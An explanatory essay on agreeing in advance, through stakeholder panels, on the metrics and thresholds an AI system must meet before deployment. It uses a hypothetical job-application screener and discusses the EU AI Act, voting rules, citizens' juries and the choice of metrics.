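# Agreeing in advance on the metrics and thresholds for deploying an AI system

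## What fixing deployment criteria in advance means and why it is done

Deploying an AI system means using it on real cases, and somebody has to decide when it is good enough for that. Often the organisation that built the system decides alone, after seeing the test results. Instead, a group can agree before the system is built on what testers will measure and how good each result must be. The system then goes into use only if it meets those thresholds.

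A *metric* is a defined quantity measured on the system, such as the share of qualified applicants a hiring tool wrongly rejects. Two honest testers can report different numbers for the same tool unless the definition specifies who judges whether an applicant is qualified and which batch of applications to use. A *threshold* is the value of a metric that separates acceptable results from unacceptable ones. A metric and its threshold together form a *deployment criterion*. The system must meet every criterion, so an excellent score on one cannot make up for a bad score on another. A *pre-commitment* is a decision that people make before development and that limits what they may decide afterwards, so a target that everyone remains free to drop later does not count.

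In a hypothetical case, a public employer receives more job applications than its staff can read, so it plans a system that selects which ones a recruiter will see and rejects the rest. A software firm is the *developer*, the organisation that builds and controls the system. The *stakeholders* are all the people the system affects other than the developer, including applicants, recruiters and the public that relies on the employer's services. A *panel* of nine people, none of them from the developer, sets the deployment criteria on the stakeholders' behalf. The panel needs *consensus*, which here means agreement under a stated rule, such as unanimity, the absence of objections or a large majority.

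Suppose, using a made-up figure, that one of the panel's criteria is that the system wrongly rejects at most 10 in every 100 qualified applicants. The system meets that criterion if testers find 9, but if they find 14, it stays out of use regardless of how fast it works or how much the employer has paid for it.

### The proposal

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) calls for a collective consensus, at the beginning of development, on the metrics and thresholds that would justify deployment. The paper approaches the question from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision.

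Bachmann and colleagues start by asking what it means to approve of a system that nobody has built yet. Stakeholders could vote yes or no, but many would honestly answer "it depends how it turns out". The researchers therefore model each stakeholder as having a set of minimum requirements that the system must meet to win that person's approval. In their example, stakeholders might accept a filter for job applications only if someone can show that its bias is low enough. Usually nobody can guarantee that in advance, but the group can fix the metrics beforehand and make the thresholds binding on the finished system. To do this, it must merge nine different sets of requirements into one. Voting theory has tools for choosing metrics and tools for choosing numbers but, as far as the researchers know, none that does both at once.

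They also allow for a second collective decision once the results are in, because it may be unclear whether the system has met a threshold, and because the first decision may have left some leeway. With the hiring system, for example, testers might find 10.3 wrongful rejections per 100 in a sample so small that the true rate could be above or below 10. Or recruiters might disagree about whether forty borderline applicants were qualified.

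Bachmann and colleagues describe that second decision as one about whether the system has in fact satisfied the requirements. If the panel may also reconsider whether 10 was the right number, it is again choosing a threshold after seeing the results, and the early agreement has achieved very little. The more leeway the panel leaves itself at the start, the harder it is to separate the two questions.

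Bachmann and colleagues want collective input on more than deployment. They go through the making of a machine-learning system, one that learns its behaviour from data, and look for choices in which the people affected have a legitimate interest. For the hiring system, the early choices would include whether to build it at all, which past applications it should learn from, and who labels them as strong or weak. Later choices would include what kind of model to use, given that some are easier to explain than others, what the training should reward, and which values the developer should instil when it adjusts the trained model. The final choices would include whether the test results justify deployment and what information and principles should steer the system once it is running.

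The group writes the deployment criteria when it authorises the project and applies them when it decides on deployment. These criteria are easy to confuse with the training objectives, which also involve metrics. But the developer might train the system to imitate recruiters' past choices, while the panel wants to know how many qualified people the system turns away. If past recruiters were unfair, the system could do very well at the training task and badly on the panel's metric, which is a good reason for the panel to have its own metric.

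Bachmann and colleagues also argue that each use of a system needs its own authorisation, because stakeholders may want different things from different uses. If the employer later wanted to use the screening system to choose staff for promotion, the panel's criteria would not apply to that use.

The paper is conceptual. It proposes no concrete institution and reports no study of a real panel, so it offers no evidence that nine people could do this well or that applicants would be better off if they did. It also calls for consensus at the beginning without arguing for that timing. Several arguments could be made for it, some stronger than others.

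### Why decide early

The most familiar reason concerns money already spent. Two years into the project, the employer has paid the developer, retrained its recruiters and promised its departments faster hiring. Then the tests show 14 wrongful rejections per 100. No decision by the panel can recover the money, so it should have no bearing on whether 14 is acceptable. But people find it very hard to write off a large investment, and the staff who championed the project have also staked their reputations on it. A panel can reject the system much more easily if it set its threshold before anyone had spent anything.

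Knowing the results distorts judgment even when no money has been spent. If the nine members decide in January what share of qualified applicants the system may wrongly reject, they have to think about applicants. By December they know the figure is 14, and they consider whether 14 is really so bad. Someone will point out that human recruiters miss good people too, and that some of the rejected applicants will apply again. Probably nobody would have raised these arguments if the result had been 7. They may be good arguments, but the panel can no longer tell whether it finds them convincing on their merits or because they let it approve the system and finish.

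Fixing the criteria in advance also lets the developer design the system to meet them. Bachmann and colleagues note that the choice of model architecture affects how explainable and how biased a system is, and that the make-up of the training data shapes its strengths and weaknesses. These choices are made early and are hard to undo. If the panel wants every rejection to come with a reason that a recruiter can check, it should say so before the developer settles on a model that cannot supply one. Early criteria also give testers time to prepare. To compare how the system treats disabled and other applicants, they need applications from both groups and a lawful way of knowing which are which, and somebody has to arrange this long before the final test.

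Early agreement may also be easier to reach. Before a system exists, nobody knows whether its mistakes will fall on older applicants, people with foreign diplomas or no particular group. A member who speaks for older applicants and a member who speaks for recent immigrants can both support a limit on the gap between groups, since either might need it. Once results show that the system treats immigrants well and older people badly, a strict limit protects older applicants, and the member who speaks for immigrants has less reason to insist on it if that means losing the system. Deciding early does not help when the conflicting interests are already clear. For example, a department that is short of staff wants applications processed quickly, and it knows that a demanding threshold may prevent the system from being deployed.

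Finally, there is the freedom to choose the metric afterwards, which makes passing surprisingly easy. Suppose a system does not deserve to pass, but chance variation in the test sample gives it a 5% chance of passing on any single metric. It then has a 95% chance of failing that metric. If testers compute 20 metrics and the results are independent of one another, the chance that it fails all of them is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, which is about 0.36. So the chance of at least one lucky pass is

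1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64,

or 64%. With a single metric fixed beforehand it is 5%. With five to choose from it is already 23%, and with ten it is 40%. Nobody has to cheat for this to happen. Someone reads down a page of disappointing results, finds one good one, and sincerely comes to believe that it captures what the system is really for.

The 64% figure assumes that the metrics are independent. Metrics computed on the same applicants tend to rise and fall together, which makes a lucky pass less likely than that. But people who choose the metric afterwards can usually also pick the threshold, leave out a bad month of data or report on only one type of job, and each of these options gives them another chance of a lucky pass. Whatever the exact figure, a pass means little if the person reporting it could have picked the test.

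A short list of criteria and a large test sample are better protection than demanding success on 20 metrics at once. If a good system has a 5% chance of failing each metric through bad luck, and the metrics are independent, it has a 64% chance of failing at least one.

### What the panel does not know yet

The main argument against fixing deployment criteria in advance is that the group knows less about the system and its use at the start of a project than at any later point.

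The panel does not know how the system will go wrong. Perhaps the hiring system learns to mark down anyone with a two-year gap in their employment, and so turns away parents and people who have been ill. If no member thought of this in January, no criterion covers it, and the system can pass every test while doing something the panel would have forbidden. The panel also does not know what is achievable. A limit of 10 wrongful rejections per 100 may be so loose that any competent developer meets it in a month, or so tight that it excludes a system that makes fewer mistakes than the recruiters do now. Nor does the panel know how people will use the system. The employer plans to use it as a first sift, with recruiters free to look through the rejected applications, but a year later the recruiters may no longer do so.

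Bachmann and colleagues concede part of this. In their formal model of a finished system, they assume that the task places hard limits on what the system can produce and that stakeholders may not be fully aware of those limits, so even one person's favourite outcome may be out of reach. They also consider it an unsolved problem to elicit preferences on technically complex decisions from people without technical training. Both difficulties are severe for a panel that sets thresholds before there is anything to look at.

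This objection is weaker than it first seems, because the arguments for deciding early require different deadlines. The arguments about known results, easier agreement and the 20 metrics only require the panel to fix its criteria before it sees the test results. The panel could first spend three months watching a rough prototype handle old applications, learn about the employment gaps, and then set its criteria before the real test on fresh data. It would know more about who would benefit from a given threshold, but it would set far better thresholds. Only the arguments about money and design require a decision before development begins, and a prototype built cheaply for this purpose weakens them only slightly.

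There is a strong case for setting the criteria before seeing the results, and a weaker one for setting them before anyone writes code. The case for setting them before coding is strongest for criteria that the developer would struggle to meet later, such as giving a checkable reason for each rejection. It may be better to set exact numbers a little later, or to set them at the start with a rule for changing them.

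### Acceptance tests and the EU AI Act

Engineers have long set criteria in advance. When a town orders a pump, the contract states how much water the pump must move at a given pressure. The town's engineers test the pump against that requirement before they accept delivery, and they don't reconsider at that point how much water the town needs. Engineers call these conditions acceptance criteria. Buyers of custom software write similar tests into their contracts, and the companies that build the most capable AI models have published safety policies that set conditions for their releases.

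The panel has a harder task with the hiring system than the town has with its pump. If the town sets the wrong figure, the town itself suffers, but a wrong figure for the hiring system can harm rejected applicants, who have no contract with the developer. Engineers can also measure the pump's flow almost exactly, while the hiring system's rate of wrongful rejection is estimated from a sample, and the next applicants may differ from those in the sample.

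The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, already contains a version of this idea for high-risk systems. Paragraph 8 of the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose. Testing must take place during development as appropriate, and in any event before the system goes on the market or into service. The Act does not define a probabilistic threshold, but the natural reading is a limit on a rate or probability, such as 10 wrongful rejections in 100, rather than a requirement that the system never make a mistake.

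"Prior" most naturally means before the testing. The paragraph doesn't require anyone to fix the numbers before development starts, so someone who writes them down a week before the final test seems to comply. It also doesn't rule out running a test halfway through, disliking the result and defining new thresholds for the next one. Article 9 describes risk management as an iterative process with regular review and updating, which is sensible for safety but gives a reluctant organisation plenty of room to change its thresholds. The duty therefore offers some protection against picking a metric after the final results, but almost none against letting money already spent influence the thresholds.

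A system that screens job applications falls under these rules because the Act's list of high-risk uses, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes systems meant to analyse and filter them. Keeping a human in the loop does not change that. For example, the European Commission classes a tool that scores and ranks candidates as high-risk even though recruiters can override it, because the scores are a primary input to the decision. A program that only organises the information in CVs into a searchable internal database is exempt.

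Article 9 does not specify who defines the metrics and thresholds, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 16* requires the provider to ensure that the system complies with the whole section of the Act that contains Article 9. AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), an unofficial copy of the law, defines a provider as a person or body, including a public authority, that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. So if the employer commissions the screening system and runs it under the employer's own name, the employer is the provider, even though the software firm wrote all the code.

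The Act differs greatly from what Bachmann and colleagues have in mind, because the provider chooses the metrics and thresholds. These must suit the system's intended purpose, which is by definition the use the provider intends. Article 9 also requires that the remaining risk be "judged to be acceptable", but it doesn't set a numerical limit or specify who decides. The employer could adopt the panel's criteria as its own predefined metrics and thresholds, which is probably the easiest way to give them some legal weight. However, Article 9(8) does not require consulting a panel or anyone else.

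The duty does not apply to any provider yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act that July, postponed it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems on the list of high-risk uses, including hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products covered by EU product legislation. Lawmakers cited late technical standards and member states' slowness in setting up the national authorities. They did not change the wording of Article 9.

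Under the amendment, the rules apply to systems already in service on the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change. If the employer in the example is a public authority, it could start using its system in the autumn of 2027, leave the design unchanged, and screen applicants for nearly three years before Article 9(8) required it to test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance.

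## Choosing who decides and what counts as agreement

The hiring system affects thousands of people, but the panel has nine seats, so somebody has to decide who fills them and how many members must agree. Both choices come before any choice of metric and can largely determine the outcome. Nine recruiters, for example, would worry about their workload, which would not concern nine rejected applicants.

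### Who sits on the panel

The usual starting principle is that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Bachmann and colleagues apply this broadly, so their stakeholders include the public at large. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) uses the example of a publicly owned rail operator that wants AI to rank job applicants. It recommends also hearing from an easily missed group, the people who "stand to be empowered or disadvantaged by how evaluation criteria are set". An applicant with an unusual career may do well under one definition of "qualified" and badly under another, so that person has a stake in the metric as well as in the system.

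The principle doesn't determine which nine people to choose, though, and it has no obvious limit, since even applicants' families have some stake in the hiring system. Bachmann and colleagues don't specify exactly who the stakeholders are. They suggest that a deliberative council with expert advisers could decide how much weight each group gets, but somebody would still have to choose the council. The employer will probably make the first choice, and it should at least publish its reasons and let people challenge them.

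One way to choose the panel is by lottery. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) describes the usual steps. Organisers invite a random sample of the population, draw members by lot from those who accept, teach them about the topic, let them deliberate, and pass their recommendations to policymakers. The larger versions, called citizens' assemblies, bring together about 100 people for about 20 days. A lottery makes it hard for anyone to fill the panel with supporters, and the members don't answer to an organisation, so they are free to change their minds.

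A panel of nine chosen by lottery is small enough to leave out sizeable groups by chance. If one applicant in ten is disabled, a random panel of nine has no disabled member 39% of the time (0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39). Organisers can reserve seats for particular groups, but only for groups they have thought of, and nine seats are too few to cover many groups. The panel also includes only people who accept the invitation.

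Organised interests could send delegates instead. A recruiters' union or a disability organisation knows the subject, has heard complaints from hundreds of members, and can persuade those members to accept the result. But delegates arrive with positions to defend. Colorado set up a task force to recommend changes to its 2024 law on AI in important decisions about consumers. Byte Back's *Colorado AI Impact Task Force Holds Final Hearing and Issues Report* says that the task force's members formed two coalitions, one from the technology industry and one from public interest groups, and agreed on little. Delegates also leave out people who have no organisation, such as most rejected job applicants.

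Bachmann and colleagues also mention expert intermediaries: advocacy groups, civil society organisations or regulators with enough technical knowledge to represent the public. An expert is much more likely than a random citizen to notice that a developer could game a metric. But experts can easily pass off their own value judgments as technical ones, and the people they represent usually cannot replace them.

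For the hiring system, a mix of randomly chosen members and delegates seems best. Five members could come from a lottery among recent applicants and the local public, and four could be delegates for recruiters, disabled applicants, older applicants and recent immigrants. Experts would advise the panel without voting. The delegates would bring knowledge that the members chosen by lottery might lack, but they could not outvote the other five.

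### Why the developer has no vote

Bachmann and colleagues leave the developer off the list of stakeholders because whoever controls or develops a system ultimately decides what it will look like, and so can influence it in ways that no stakeholder can. They make this assumption in their formal model, and it would hold even if every developer were perfectly honest.

The software firm also has a conflict of interest, since it wants its system to pass. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) gives this reason for having outsiders assess AI systems. Public distrust of technology companies is another reason. In a survey that EPFL, the Swiss technology institute in Lausanne, reported with its 2025 citizens' assembly on AI, 57% of respondents trusted universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, and 10% trusted technology companies.

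The developer knows better than anyone what is technically achievable, and a panel that never hears from it will probably set some foolish criteria. The developer should therefore give evidence and answer questions, then leave the room before the vote.

The employer's position is less clear. It did not write the code, but it will decide whether to switch the system on, and Bachmann and colleagues exclude whoever is "actually in control" as well as whoever builds the system. On that reading, the managers who commissioned the system should be witnesses too. Recruiters can reasonably be among those who decide, because they have to work with the system and did not choose to buy it.

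### What counts as agreement

Unanimity requires all nine members to say yes. Absence of objection requires only that nobody says no, so a member with doubts can let a proposal through without endorsing it. A large majority might be seven of the nine. A simple majority of five is enough to make a decision, but it would be strange to call it a consensus when four people disagree.

A group can reach agreement more easily if it requires no objections rather than unanimity, but this rule favours confident people. When the chair asks whether anyone objects, a member who stays quiet may agree, may not have followed the discussion, or may not want to delay the meeting. Asking each member in turn helps a little, and a secret ballot helps more.

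Social choice theorists also use "unanimity" for the much weaker principle that a procedure should not choose an option if everyone prefers another. Bachmann and colleagues call this principle uncontroversial, and a simple majority vote between two options satisfies it. Requiring all nine members to approve a proposal is far stricter. If each member independently has a 90% chance of accepting a proposal, all nine accept it only 39% of the time, while at least seven accept it 95% of the time.

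People can also vote the same way for different reasons. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) distinguishes between consensus, compromise and acquiescence to difference. Suppose three members vote for a limit of 10 wrongful rejections per 100. One thinks 10 is right. Another wanted 5 but accepted 10 in exchange for a strict limit on the gap between groups. The third still thinks 10 is wrong but accepts that the others see it differently. If someone later removes the limit on the gap, the second member's agreement to 10 no longer holds, so the panel should record which criteria it agreed to as part of a bargain.

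### What happens without agreement

The default outcome when the panel cannot agree matters as much as the voting rule. If the panel needs unanimity and the default is no deployment, any member can stop the system by refusing to sign. The delegate for older applicants could demand an extra criterion in exchange for a vote, and the employer would be under pressure to accept because it had already promised faster hiring.

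Now suppose the default is deployment without any criteria. Under the same voting rule, the power shifts to members who want the system quickly, because any one of them can reject every limit the others propose.

The outcome also depends on whether the panel votes on the whole list of criteria or on each one separately. If each criterion needs seven of nine votes, three members can keep a limit off the list even though the other six want it. Because the system only has to meet the criteria on the list, requiring more votes then makes it easier for the system to pass.

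In Colorado, the default helped supporters of the 2024 AI law only until the legislature was willing to change it. When the task force failed to agree in early 2025, the law still stood, so its supporters had less need to compromise than its critics. Legislators later postponed the law from February to 30 June 2026, according to Government Technology. A new working group then unanimously backed a different framework, according to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations*. In May the governor signed a replacement. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026) reports that it omits the earlier law's mandatory impact assessments and its duty of reasonable care. The hiring panel would have the same weakness if the employer could dissolve it after a deadlock.

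Not deploying is the natural default when the system's mistakes would fall on people who never agreed to it. But the recruiters who carry on in the meantime also make mistakes. Suppose they wrongly reject 20 of every 100 qualified applicants and the system would wrongly reject 12. A deadlock then leads to eight more wrongful rejections per 100 qualified applicants, which a holdout who thinks only about the system's errors will miss.

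For the hiring system, it seems reasonable to require seven votes to approve the whole list of criteria, and not to deploy the system without that approval. No single member could block the project, but three members who thought the criteria unfair to applicants could.

### Two juries on accuracy and explanation

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two citizens' juries that considered a question of this kind in Manchester and Coventry in 2019. A citizens' jury is a small group of ordinary people who hear evidence over several days and then answer a policy question. The organisers chose 18 jurors per city from 451 applicants to resemble England's population in age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment. They also tried to match the range of public opinion on automated decisions. Jurors received £500 for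 five days, and three independent overseers checked the materials for bias.

The jurors compared three AI systems. System A explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than a human expert. System B matched the expert and gave a partial explanation, and system C beat the expert but gave no explanation. The 36 jurors voted anonymously on which system to use in each of four settings:

| Setting | System A (full explanation) | System B (partial explanation) | System C (most accurate) |
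|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donor kidneys | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The 36 jurors were not unanimous in any setting. If the rule had required seven votes in nine, or 78%, system C would have won in both medical settings, and recruitment and criminal justice would have ended in deadlock. Under a simple majority, system B would also have won in recruitment, with 56%, but no system reached half the votes in criminal justice.

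The jurors had sensible reasons for treating recruitment differently. They didn't think a job had a single best candidate, so accuracy mattered less to them, and they thought an explanation could help a rejected applicant do better next time. This supports Bachmann and colleagues' view that each use of a system needs its own authorisation.

The two juries also disagreed about recruitment. Manchester's jurors split evenly, six for each system, while 14 of Coventry's 18, or seven in nine, chose system B. Both juries had the same facilitators, materials and presentations. If all 36 people had voted independently and the city made no difference, a gap that large in support for system B would occur only about 2% of the time. But jurors who spend five days together do not vote independently, and a few persuasive people can sway the rest. An employer that had convened only the Coventry jury could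 have announced a clear public preference, though the Manchester jury had none. A panel of nine is half the size of either jury, so its verdict could depend even more on who is on it.

Differences between the witnesses may also have influenced the votes, as Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge. In the medical settings, jurors heard from people close to those affected, including a patient waiting for a kidney. In the recruitment setting, they heard from recruitment agency staff, who would use the system, but not from job seekers. The researchers also chose the accuracy figures to give jurors a clear choice, so the votes don't measure how much accuracy people would give up for an explanation from a real system.

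### Agreeing on words and disagreeing on the level

The juries chose between finished options, but a more recent British deliberation asked people about the standard itself. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and the government wanted to know what the public thought of that phrase. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports on six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, in Stirling, and in and around Acle, a rural community in Norfolk. Drivers and non-drivers met separately.

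Respondents seem to have moved towards agreement over the course of the workshops. Beforehand, 37.9% of 87 respondents thought "careful and competent" was a reasonable benchmark. Afterwards, 72.6% of 84 did, and the share who were unsure fell from 44.8% to 16.7%.

But many participants had endorsed the phrase "careful and competent driver" while imagining very different levels of safety. Some put the standard at the top 5% of drivers, and one thought that half of all drivers already met it. Most rejected the average driver as too low a standard, and people accepted the benchmark only once it was clear that it meant something better than average.

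The hiring panel could easily make the same mistake. All nine members could vote for "acceptably low bias" and discover only when the test results arrived that they meant different things by it. Having to choose a number would reveal the disagreement while there is still time to deal with it.

The rise in support is also hard to interpret. Participants were given the explanation that made the benchmark more attractive in the workshops themselves, and there was no comparison group to separate the effect of deliberation from changes that would have happened anyway. The Department for Transport notes that the survey respondents were not a representative sample. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a better design. In October 2025 the lab brought together 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado to discuss the rules in Colorado's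 AI law, including rules on AI at work, and compared them with control groups of 273 and 67 people.

Participants in the British workshops generally did not want developers to set their own standards or assess their own performance. When the final survey asked which evidence of safety they would trust most, 35 of the 84 chose independent certification or audits. The next most popular answer was real-world safety results, which 16 chose.

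### Consultation and control

A rejected applicant may fairly ask why the decision of nine strangers should count. The answer depends partly on who they are, whom they heard from and how they reached the decision. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* lists useful questions for judging a discussion, such as whether people justify their claims and whether anyone changes position. *Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods* offers a tool for rating how well organisers ran a citizens' jury, which its developers tried on an Australian jury on AI in healthcare.

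A fair discussion can still produce a bad threshold, so the result also has to serve the people it affects. If qualified applicants fare worse under the panel's criteria than they did before, the fairness of the discussion does little to make up for that.

The panel's decision must also have some force. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, propose a scale called the Democracy Levels, which measures how much power an organisation has handed to a democratic process. Applied to the employer and its panel, the levels look like this:

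| Level | What it would mean for the hiring system |
|---|---|
| L0 | The employer sets the criteria alone. |
| L1 | The panel gives advice, and the employer interprets it as it likes. |
| L2 | The panel writes usable criteria, which stand unless the employer amends or vetoes them under rules fixed beforehand. |
| L3 | The panel's criteria bind the employer, provided they are feasible and within the panel's remit. |
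| L4 | A set event, such as a new version of the system, automatically starts another binding process. |
| L5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how to hold such processes. |

L1 is consultation, and control begins at L3. Pre-commitment, as used here, requires at least L3, because at L2 the employer can still veto a criterion it dislikes. Even at L3, an employer could avoid an expensive criterion by calling it infeasible, so someone other than the employer should judge what is feasible.

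How much power a body has over a company's decisions can differ greatly from how well it represents the public. Ovadya and colleagues place Meta's Oversight Board at L4 for rulings on individual posts because those rulings bind the company, but the board was not designed to represent the public. Meta intends its Community Forums on AI to be representative, but they only inform its decisions, which puts them at L1. Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, in which a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and evaluated principles for a model, is also arguably at L1.

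A higher level is not always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that a binding process with uninformed or unrepresentative members can commit an organisation to a poor decision. They see the strongest moral case for handing over power when a decision harms or benefits third parties who cannot easily opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the process. One of their examples is deciding which safety thresholds a model must meet before release. The hiring system also fits, because its mistakes harm applicants, who can avoid it only by giving up on the job.

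### Objections to lay panels

Critics say ordinary people don't know enough to set criteria for AI. Ovadya and colleagues agree that laypeople should not make technical decisions, but point out that many decisions about AI depend heavily on values. They add that citizens' assemblies have handled similarly complex problems with experts' help. The British jurors' reasoning about recruitment supports this reply.

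The driving workshops are less encouraging, because participants had a limited understanding of collision rates and discussing casualty figures mainly reinforced what they already believed. Those who thought most drivers were careful found the number of deaths and serious injuries proportionate, while the others found it high. This is a serious problem for a panel that has to choose a number. Lay members are well placed to decide which harms matter and how to weigh them, but setting an exact threshold is harder for them. Experts would have to explain what "10 in 100" means, including how many people it affects each year and how many the recruiters wrongly reject now.

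Consensus can also hide dissent. Reporting only the 72.6% hides the dispute over careful and competent drivers. In *Societal views on using risk-based innovations to inform cancer screening*, three British juries accepted in principle that new tools could estimate people's cancer risk and guide screening, but all three attached caveats that would be lost in a headline. Anonymous voting makes it easier to disagree, as do Delphi surveys, in which experts answer privately over several rounds. The panel should also publish its vote count and the minority's reasons, so that when the system scores 9, for example, people know if two members thought the limit should be 5.

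The most damaging objection to public participation is that organisations invite the public and then do what they had already planned. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026), a forum in November 2025 gathered considered feedback from a representative sample of 503 people in India and the United States, in collaboration with companies such as Microsoft and PayPal. The companies may well have learned something from this feedback, but they were free to ignore it. Some companies do even less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of AI companies' safety policies, gave one company 0% for consulting the public or regulators about acceptable risk.

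Consultation can still have an effect. The findings of van der Veer and colleagues informed official British guidance on explaining AI decisions. But before asking people for five days of their time, an organisation should announce what it must do with the panel's answer, or say that it wants only advice. A permanent body would also help, because at L1 the organisation decides when to consult and what to ask. Data-Driven Innovation's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a proposal for a permanent British assembly.

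### When agreement is itself the condition

Agreement can itself be a deployment criterion, as well as a way to choose criteria. The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, uses it this way. The letter, given in full in the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) defines superintelligence as AI vastly more capable than humans. The prohibition would not be lifted until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and there is "strong public buy-in". The letter had over 50,000 signatories when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety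 Newsletter 65* covered it.

The letter sensibly leaves scientists to judge whether the technology is safe and the public to judge whether it wants it. Both conditions must hold, so public enthusiasm cannot make up for scientific doubt. The letter is also explicit about the default, which is prohibition until someone shows that both conditions hold. A signatory writing in Asia Times contrasts this with the temporary pause that campaigners sought in 2023, which would have ended even if nothing had improved.

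The two conditions are incomplete as deployment criteria, however, because the letter gives no thresholds and doesn't specify which scientists count or who would declare the conditions met. If 80% of AI researchers thought superintelligence would be safe and 20% expected disaster, some people would call that a broad consensus and others would be horrified. If consensus meant near-unanimity, a small group of scientists could block development indefinitely. Many signatories might welcome that, given what they think is at stake, but they should say openly that they are choosing that voting rule.

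Public support is just as hard to define. A commenter on plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), a forum post about the letter, quoted a poll in which 64% of respondents opposed developing superhuman AI until it is proven safe and 5% supported the current fast, unregulated development. These figures suggest that strong buy-in did not exist in 2025, but they don't establish what would count as buy-in later. In the driving workshops, support for a safety benchmark nearly doubled after one session, partly because the organisers explained it more appealingly. Anyone who wanted the prohibition lifted would have a strong incentive to do the same, so the wording of the question, the information people receive and the required level of support would have to be set before the campaign began.

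## Choosing the metrics

Once the panel has members and a voting rule, it needs metrics to vote on. Its members arrive with worries, such as that the system may be unfair or that recruiters may stop thinking for themselves. These worries are too vague to test, so the panel has to turn each one into a metric.

### From a worry to a number

The panel starts by writing down what the system is for. In the rail example that Holmes and colleagues invented, the intended use is ranking applicants for one kind of post, Rail Operations Controller, before interview. The panel can use a statement this narrow to work out whose applications to test on and what "qualified" should mean. It should also write down foreseeable unintended uses, such as overworked recruiters treating the system's rejections as final.

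The next step is to list the harms and benefits in the words of the people who expect them. The rail operator's staff want to know whether the tool saves time or creates rework, whether they will lose skills by relying on it, and whether they will be blamed for its mistakes. Holmes and colleagues attach a named concept to each concern, such as productivity, over-reliance or accountability, and then describe how the problem would come about. For example, screeners who are short of time might simply take the names at the top of the list, or a chatbot's summary might influence how they read an application. That description suggests measuring how often screeners override the ranking, in which direction, and whether they read the summary before the application. It also shows that testers can't observe over-reliance by running the software on old applications, because it only happens when people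 use the software under pressure.

Each quantity then needs an exact definition, a population and a source of data. For the hiring system, the result might look like this:

| Worry | Metric | Where testers measure it | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good people lose their chance | Share of qualified applicants the system rejects | Recent applications, which two recruiters have judged without seeing the system's answer | Can block deployment |
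| One group fares worse | Difference between groups in that share | The same applications, with group membership recorded lawfully | Can block deployment |
| Recruiters drown in weak applications | Share of the applicants passed to recruiters who are qualified | The same applications | Can block deployment |
| Nobody can explain a rejection | Share of rejections with a reason that a recruiter can check | A random sample of rejections | Can block deployment |
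| Recruiters stop looking at rejected applications | Share of rejected applications that recruiters open, and how many they reinstate | A live trial | Tracked |
| Hiring stays slow | Days from application to interview | A live trial | Tracked |

A metric should be able to block deployment only if the panel would refuse a system that failed it, however good the other results were. Testers must also be able to measure it before deployment, and the result must depend mainly on the system. The number of days to an interview fails that last condition because it depends mainly on when managers are free. Over-reliance on the system could do more damage than anything else in the table, but a short trial would probably not reveal it, because recruiters are more careful when someone is watching. The panel could instead track it and agree now what to do if it gets worse.

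Each extra blocking metric gives a good system another chance to fail through bad luck, which is a reason not to let every metric block deployment. *Statement 12* of the Australian government's AI standard also warns that tracking irrelevant metrics leads to false incidents. It adds that relying on a single metric can lead to false confidence, and tells agencies to choose several that complement each other. The hiring panel's first and third metrics complement each other because a system can easily do well on one by doing badly on the other.

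The panel should also record what it left out. NIST's *Measure*, part of a playbook from the US standards agency, recommends documenting the metrics an organisation considered but did not use, and the risks it will not measure and why. This takes little effort and makes it harder to cheat later. If the panel rejected "share of rejected applicants who complain" in January because few people bother to complain, the employer can't easily present a low complaint rate in December as proof of success.

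Holmes and colleagues offer no evidence that their process leads to better metrics, since nobody has yet tried it on a real deployment. They also point out that many organisations lack the skills and paperwork it requires. Still, a panel that skipped these steps would have to use whatever figures the developer already had, which it probably computed to compare versions of its model.

### Value judgments inside "accuracy"

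Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", and someone on the panel will probably suggest a similar requirement. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) examines what that would involve and concludes that accuracy depends on a series of judgments about which errors matter, and to whom.

The makers of one app say it detects melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. Accuracy, in the ordinary statistical sense, is the share of all answers that are correct. If only 2 in every 1,000 moles were melanomas, an app that always answered "no cancer" would be 99.8% accurate and would miss every case. Likewise, if 5 of every 100 job applicants are qualified, a system that rejects everyone is 95% accurate.

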